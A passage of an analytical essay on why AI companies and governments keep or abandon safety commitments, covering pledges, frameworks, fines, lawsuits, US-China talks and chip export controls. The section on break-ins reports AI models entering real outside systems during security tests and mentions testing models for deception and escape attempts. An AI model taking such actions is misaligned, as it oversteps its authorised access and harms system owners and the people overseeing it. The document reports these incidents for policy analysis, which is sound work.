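| Outside auditors certify a management system | ISO 14001 supports it; Responsible Care after 2005 does not | Mixed |
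| Firms cannot gain by staying out | Every nuclear operator belongs to INPO | Weak: one industry with little competition |
| Rivals see one another's results | INPO's meetings of chief executives | Weak: nobody has tested it separately |
| Members are able to carry out the duties | Poor performers improved least in Short and Toffel's study and Boudreau's experiment | Moderate that weak firms struggle; weak that help solves the problem |

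INPO and the Accord each combined several of these features, so we can't tell from their success which ones were necessary. The Accord published its inspection reports and INPO keeps its own confidential, perhaps because INPO's inspectors need engineers to admit mistakes, while the Accord's could see hazards such as missing fire doors for themselves.

Each of the three main industry programmes followed a disaster, but the disasters didn't determine how strict the programmes were. Bhopal killed more people than Rana Plaza, yet the chemical association let its members grade themselves for well over a decade.

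## What moves AI companies to keep safety commitments

Unlike chemical, nuclear and clothing companies, AI companies began promising safety measures before a major disaster, so many of their pledges concern dangers that have not yet appeared. This makes it hard to know whether a company would keep its pledges if it had a reason to break them.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. For example, they agreed to search their models for dangerous abilities and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies signed that September. When Apple joined in July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

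Anthropic published its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. They consist of if-then promises. For instance, if a model could help someone with modest resources make a biological weapon, Anthropic has to add stricter safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies, now usually called safety frameworks.

These three frameworks helped inspire the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Twenty companies eventually signed. Each promised to set limits on the risk it would accept, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay within them.

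The signatories also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that eight of the twenty did not, including all three Chinese signatories. More than half of the frameworks that companies had published or announced by November 2025 dated from that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline and upcoming laws probably pushed some companies to act sooner when the early examples had not.

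### Did they do what they told the White House?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence for a yes. Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

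The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI got 83, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, while Apple, which had signed five months before the cutoff, got 13.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images, averaging 92 percent. But half of them made no models of that kind and received most or all of their points without doing anything, much as a landlocked country complies with a whaling ban. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but only 17 fits its scores for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

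These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could protect its weights well and say nothing about it, since describing its security might help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company managed to disclose something on every question about weights.

A yes also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. Every company described what its models could do, but it would have done that anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories scored an average of 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Researchers studying the IMF's rules on payments faced the same selection problem. It is worse for the AI commitments, because the White House never required companies to report what they had done, let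 alone what they had changed.

### Grades for the frameworks

A safety framework can be weak even if the company that wrote it follows it fully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company with the median score could triple it to 54 percent by adopting the best existing practice on each criterion.

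Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. This wording makes it very hard for outsiders to tell when a company has broken its promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four did worse and only Meta did better.

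According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute campaigns against large-scale AI risks, and several of the reviewers share its views. Mistral complained that the method penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey received the four lowest scores, so not answering may explain part of the gap between them and the others. Still, these problems don't easily explain why grades fell between two editions that used nearly the same indicators.

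### How the pause pledges came loose

Anthropic's original policy required it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials produced results only after more powerful models were out. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need, such as protecting its weights from the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any company acting alone. The company also argued that if one developer paused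 while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

The ambiguity of the tests is a weak reason to drop a promise to pause, since Anthropic says it added safeguards whenever it was unsure. The difficulty of the safeguards is a stranger reason, because a promise to pause until safeguards are ready matters most when they are very hard to build. But Anthropic made the promise hoping that other companies and governments would be ready to act by then, and they weren't. Pausing alone does little good if rivals reach the same danger a few months later.

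Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that any model met them, but it says it rejected that option because doing so would have defeated the pledge's purpose. Instead, it separated what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals, grade itself on them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months.

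OpenAI had earlier made its safety requirements depend on its rivals' conduct. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition becomes easier to meet as rivals behave worse. For example, if a competitor has already released a model that helps people write computer viruses, a second such model adds less risk than the first.

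The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges too. It quotes one of its reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' frameworks, since OpenAI's still requires safeguards.

By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a possible joint pause. Every offer depended on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Suppose five companies each promise to pause once the other four have paused. All five can keep that promise forever without pausing, because none has agreed to go first. A government or an outside inspector could have them all pause at once, but the companies have not said who would decide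 when the pause would begin and end.

### The Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Accord's four layers are safety controls, an internal team to monitor them, an outside auditor, and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as voluntary but "morally binding".

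The Accord had no deadlines at first. In December the six companies agreed to form the monitoring teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

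These dates are an improvement on 2023, since anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies appear to be writing the standards themselves, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant with rules that require very little. Outside certification had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents in the American chemical industry, perhaps for a similar reason.

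The threat behind the Accord is also vague, whereas the nuclear operators had a regulator that could close their plants. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to give the Accord legal force, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a planned ten-person oversight board. But on the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

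The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. An earlier list in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* had six governments and ten companies. The declaration remains open to other signatories.

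The Paris Call's firmest promise is that developers will build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Its promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could arguably keep that promise by carrying on as before. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth.

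### Fines, courts and customers

The European Union's AI Act has turned some promises into legal duties. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give regulators a safety framework. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines under them until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, without moving the date for these fines.

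California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and was due to take effect in January 2027.

| Law | Maximum fine | For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | $600 million |
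| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million to $3 million |

Suppose this company would lose $300 million by delaying a model to finish the tests it had promised. A $1 million fine would not change its decision, even if it were certain to pay. The European maximum fine would change it if the company thought it would more likely than not have to pay. Small fines can also encourage the behaviour they penalise, as the one at the Haifa day-care centres did.

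California's approach also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic handles the legal requirements in a separate compliance document. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for these requirements that May, and says its older one includes practices beyond what the law requires. Separate documents make it easier for a company to loosen its voluntary promises without changing its legal ones.

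The laws have nevertheless changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached. Similar timing in eastern Europe pointed to material pressure. The timing is much weaker evidence of whether the companies run their tests more carefully.

Courts are another source of pressure. Families have brought wrongful-death suits claiming that chatbots encouraged suicide. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws on unfair business practices, and they rely partly on warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The case is too new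 to have changed anyone's conduct. If it succeeds, it could cost the companies far more than any fine, but executives might also respond by no longer discussing the dangers in public.

The most forceful intervention so far was a direct order. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department had Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended on national security grounds within days of its release. The department later restricted an OpenAI model. A government can stop a release even if the company's framework allows it.

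Governments are also customers, and they can use that position to press companies to drop safety commitments. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company risked losing business by keeping a safety limit.

### What other companies think

Anthropic says it published its safety framework partly to start a "race to the top", and it credits the framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt theirs. The order of events and the resemblance between the documents fit this account. But all three companies had made commitments to the White House in the summer of 2023 and expected regulation, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written something similar anyway.

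Companies have also imitated each other in weakening their commitments. Four leading companies weakened their pause pledges, and several that had banned military uses of their models reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Each retreat makes the next one less embarrassing. Competition for contracts also explains part of this, so we can't tell from the pattern alone how much was due to acculturation.

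If companies cared a great deal about looking responsible, the ones that signed the most pledges should try to earn good grades.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | C |
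| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | D+ |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not graded |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes, through SpaceX | No | F |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | F |

That idea fits the top of the table but not the bottom. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full one. Four months later, Mistral signed the Paris Call.

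Little direct evidence shows that scorecards change what AI companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had taken part after showing almost no interest at first. But answering a survey takes little effort, and the grades mostly went down. Nobody has yet tested these grades as thoroughly as Kelley and Simmons tested the trafficking ones.

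Grades might influence companies more through recruitment. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation when it affects whom they can hire. A researcher with offers from three companies may well choose the one with the best reputation for safety. This pressure is partly material, because companies compete for the same few thousand people.

### Founders and employees

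Some people at these companies want to keep the safety commitments because they believe in them. Anthropic says its policy worked as an "internal forcing function", meaning that staff treated safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and so built them faster. The company is judging its own success, but the account is plausible because employees who already worry about a danger can use a written rule to win an argument with colleagues who want to launch.

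Employees can also leave. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the resignation and reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports.

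Employees who stayed were worried too. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported in November that many employees at both companies doubted anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow or withhold releases, but that keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe. Both replies leave the decision with the company and give outsiders no date or threshold to check.

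In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. Whether that would help depends on how much influence they have inside the companies. Suppose 30 of a company's researchers would refuse to work on a reckless release, and it takes 25 refusals to stop one. If ten of the 30 resign and the company replaces them with less worried people, only 20 are left to refuse, too few to stop the release. But public resignations can alert voters and legislators, who have powers that employees lack.

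Staff don't always use their influence to push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless it brought him back. Many of them held shares whose value depended on the company's success. Within days, the board agreed to reinstate him.

### Promises that cost something

A commitment is best tested when keeping it becomes expensive. In one early case, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

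| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework (Seoul signatories) | Staff time | 12 of 20 had done so by late 2025 |
| Add stricter safeguards against biological weapons (Anthropic) | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic | Kept in May 2025 |
| Give a fifth of its computing power to one safety team (OpenAI) | A large number of scarce chips | Broken, according to *Fortune* |
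| Refuse military work (several companies) | Defence contracts | Dropped between 2024 and 2026 |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (four companies) | Possibly their place in the race | Weakened or withdrawn |
| Refuse uses in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (Anthropic) | A Pentagon contract | Kept in February 2026 |

Even for the biological safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard about a week before they took effect, so that it no longer covered theft by some of the company's own insiders. The revision is dated 14 May 2025 in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

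Competition is the most obvious reason for the failures. A company that pauses loses customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* recounts that an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competition can't explain every failure. Appointing a senior executive to be responsible for risk costs a large company almost nothing, yet the median score for doing so in Stelling and colleagues' study was zero. Most of the practices they looked for were also in use, at least partly, at one or more companies that were still competing.

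Companies have sometimes made sacrifices for safety that they had not pledged to make. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The company said its safety framework had not required it to do so.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest example of a company keeping a costly promise. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The company lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other contractors. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge the same week.

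The company most likely refused out of conviction, because it could have avoided the penalty by giving way. But refusing also had some benefits. Its app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, and backing down would have infuriated many of its employees. The refusal didn't deprive the Pentagon of AI, because OpenAI announced a deal within hours and said it contained similar limits.

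Anthropic also had trouble knowing what effect its limits had. According to the Future of Life Institute, interviewers later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

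## What moves governments to accept and keep AI safety obligations

Governments can make AI companies test their models, but they have promised one another very little. By December 2026 no treaty on AI safety was in force, and the two leading powers, the United States and China, had agreed mainly to keep talking.

### What governments have signed

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the nearest thing to a binding agreement. It commits its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but by October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including three Council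 of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three.

Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about the most dangerous models. It excludes national defence, lets governments exempt national security work, and lets each party decide how to apply it to private companies.

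Governments have made their other promises in declarations with no legal force. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The leading powers split over later declarations.

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
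| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| A Coruña, on military AI, February 2026 | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Britain also refused the 2025 Paris statement, complaining that it was vague about global governance and contained too little on national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The two non-military declarations that both powers signed, at Bletchley and New Delhi, contain no duty that either could clearly break, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted.

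The United Nations has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly approved the experts' appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July and will meet again in New York in 2027. GDN Online reported that the Dialogue's organizers did not intend it to produce a treaty.

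At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports, so someone else will have to hold governments to his deadline.

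### Two accounts of the same talks

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The American and Chinese governments described this deal in nearly the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, but the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement called it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed to a more serious gap. Nobody had said which kinds of incident would have to be reported. If a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing might have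 to report it only if the model had acted by itself, or also if criminals had used it, or not at all. Both sides planned another round of talks for November, but neither seems to have published any results from it.

The accounts of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military AI, but reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

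Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour from a software-generated list counts as "involved", and each government can decide for itself which operations are "major". At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

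### Whom could argument persuade?

AI safety meets only some of Checkel's conditions for persuasion. Uncertainty is high. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the UN's scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could do catastrophic damage, with or without human misuse, and that scientists and governments were struggling to keep up. Many governments also have few officials who understand AI, which makes them novices in Checkel's sense.

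The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to inform governments. They commissioned it at Bletchley, and about a hundred experts write it under Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition in January 2025. The report summarizes evidence without recommending policies, so officials can use it without seeming to take orders. But *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the second edition, in February 2026. Officials with doubts also can't question a long public document the way they can question a working party.

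The best reason to expect argument to work on countries that do not lead in AI comes from the political scientist Peter Haas's study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which governments that disliked each other agreed on pollution controls from the 1970s. Haas credits a network of marine scientists, whom governments turned to for advice because they were unsure what was happening to the sea. Countries such as Egypt and Algeria became much keener on the controls once these scientists gained influence in their ministries. An AI specialist in a small country's digital ministry could play the same role. However, Egypt had its own sewage to treat, and a government with no large AI developer would have no comparable way to act on the advice, even if it were entirely convinced.

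Argument may have reached one leading power, China. Since October 2023, senior Chinese and Western scientists have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small, mostly private gatherings. Participants have included Bengio and Andrew Yao, probably China's most eminent computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In August 2024, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that concern about such risks had moved quickly from the fringe of Chinese debate to the country's elite. A month earlier, the Communist Party's leadership had called for a system to oversee AI safety.

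This resembles the contacts that brought American ideas about missile defence to Moscow. The scientists are respected at home, they meet in private, and some can reach the leadership. But the Communist Party likes to supervise any powerful technology, so it might have called for oversight without hearing from them. Chinese officials' internal papers could show whether the scientists influenced the decision, but outsiders don't have them.

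Conditions look worse in Washington. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The people he is most likely to trust on AI also disagree. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. Officials can therefore find an expert to support whichever side they prefer. The issue is also highly politicized, because American leaders discuss AI mainly as a race with China.

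### Did the break-ins change minds?

New evidence can sometimes move governments when argument can't. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation but had been left connected to the internet. Meta and Google then confirmed that some of their models had also got into real companies' systems.

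The dates indicate that the break-ins did not prompt the talks between the United States and China. Reuters reported the planned talks on 21 July, nine days before Anthropic's first disclosure (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026), and the two presidents had already discussed AI in May. Officials might have known about the incidents before the public did, but there is no sign that they did.

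The break-ins could still have influenced what the talks produced. Bessent focused on setting up the incident channel the weekend before the September summit, when all of these cases were already public. He later said the channel was meant to let each side quickly warn the other about serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). But public calls for regulation were also growing in those weeks, so he may have been responding to American voters. He may also have been planning for a danger he already believed in.

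Concern about AI has spread. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised worries about AI at the General Assembly's main week in September 2026, up from three in 2017. But that period includes the arrival of ChatGPT and nine years of headlines, so a comparison with 2025 would better show the effect of the break-ins. Acculturation may also explain part of the rise, since leaders tend to raise whatever their peers are raising.

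### Institutes and strategies that governments copied

AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, spread much as science ministries did. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the same week of November 2023. Within about 15 months, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India had set up or announced their own. Ten members, including the EU, formed an international network in November 2024. Australia and Kenya joined before they had institutes.

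National AI strategies had spread earlier. Canada published the first in 2017, and by Stanford University's count about 75 countries had one by the end of 2023. UNESCO, which once recommended that states create science ministries, has a standard questionnaire that governments use to assess their readiness for AI. Finnemore's work on those ministries makes acculturation a plausible explanation, since many of these countries have no company that could build a frontier model. Practical benefits could also explain the spread, since a strategy can attract investors and an institute gives a country access to research it couldn't afford to do alone.

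AI safety institutes show some signs of decoupling. Apart from the EU's AI Office, they have mostly depended on companies to hand over models voluntarily, so a country can have an institute without being able to stop a model's release. China's counterpart, which dates from February 2025, is a coalition of existing research bodies. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad.

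The leading institutes later showed something like decoupling in reverse, as governments dropped the word "safety", perhaps to please Washington, while their staff continued the work. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the United States removed "safety" from the name of its own that June, and the international network followed in December. The British institute still tests models for deception and for attempts to escape control.

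### China's audience and America's

Johnston's study of China provides the strongest example of acculturation influencing a leading power. China accepted limits on nuclear testing partly to look responsible to non-Western states that could do little to reward it. It is now seeking their approval again through its AI diplomacy. In July 2024, more than 140 countries sponsored its UN General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. China has also proposed a world AI organization based in Shanghai. At a conference there in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

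A country seeking approval will do what its audience values, though, and this audience mostly wants access to AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the Bridgetown summit's final appeal asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, and that participants proposed regional pools of chips. China can win a lot of approval from these governments by offering cheap models, without accepting any limit on its own models. Participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. If more of them made supporting it a condition of their praise, China would have a reason to do so.

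It is harder to name a reference group for the United States. Only Paraguay sided with it in the vote on the UN panel. British officials in 1948 worried about this sort of embarrassment, but American officials seemed proud of it. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit that month that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Because the administration's supporters distrust the UN, being outvoted there may even help it, as defying Obama may have helped Museveni.

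Status rivalry with China may be the best way to move the United States to accept AI safety obligations. *Pathways to Socialisation* found that rivalry for status with the West drew China and Russia into Western practices, and the same could happen in reverse. Bessent told an American audience in November that the two countries should show how great powers can combine competition with responsible leadership. An American president might dislike hearing that China had the safer AI. So far, though, American officials have compared the two countries' models mainly on capability.

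Acculturation is more promising for middle-sized countries. At Bridgetown, Finland's minister said the summit had heeded a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Nordic governments care what other Nordic governments do, and others could well join the call. But again, the models are in other countries.

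### What the chip controls are for

The United States has one obvious means of pressure, its control over exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In October 2022 it restricted those exports to China. Officials said the technology could help China build weapons, speed up its military's decisions and abuse human rights. Washington has changed the rules many times since, for several purposes.

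| Date | Change | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced chips to China | Slow a military rival |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay 15% of revenue from certain chip sales to China | Raise money |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip for a 25% share | Raise money; keep Chinese firms buying American |
| November 2026 | Restricts access further, including through data centres abroad | Slow a rival |

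None of these versions offered China chips in return for safer AI, so safer conduct would not have helped China get the chips it wanted. The Commerce Department issued its latest restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which would have given Chinese officials no reason to expect a reward for good behaviour.

The reward is probably shrinking too. Asia Times reports that, according to Chinese commentators, more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent himself said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was many years behind. China can also retaliate. After the American tariffs of 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

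CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* argues that Beijing wants to forestall new tariffs and export controls. That gives Beijing a reason to attend talks even if it isn't concerned about safety, so outsiders should be careful about treating its attendance as evidence of such concern.

Nobody is well placed to put similar pressure on the United States. A few allies supply things it can't easily replace, such as chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and chips made in Taiwan. But Taiwan depends on American protection, and the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China largely at Washington's request. The EU can fine American companies under its AI Act, but not the American government, which has threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

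Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers could coerce each other anyway. They expect that if one country came close to dominating others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each country would hold back, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. But satellites can spot a missile launch, while a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one, so a nervous government might attack too early or too late. The threat would also deter only a bid for dominance, so a government could heed it and still release untested models.

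Material pressure is much more promising for everyone else. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify whether each country regulates AI properly. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The nearest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to outlaw terrorist financing, largely because banks treated the list as a warning about risk.

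Smaller countries have already changed course to get chips. The Emirati company G42 moved away from Chinese suppliers to keep its access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. That demand was about security, but a supplier could require safety tests in the same way. In January 2025 the Biden administration took a step towards this with a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries but let approved foreign data centres exceed the caps if they met security standards. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before most of it took effect. Such a scheme would also work less well if China offered chips and models with fewer conditions.

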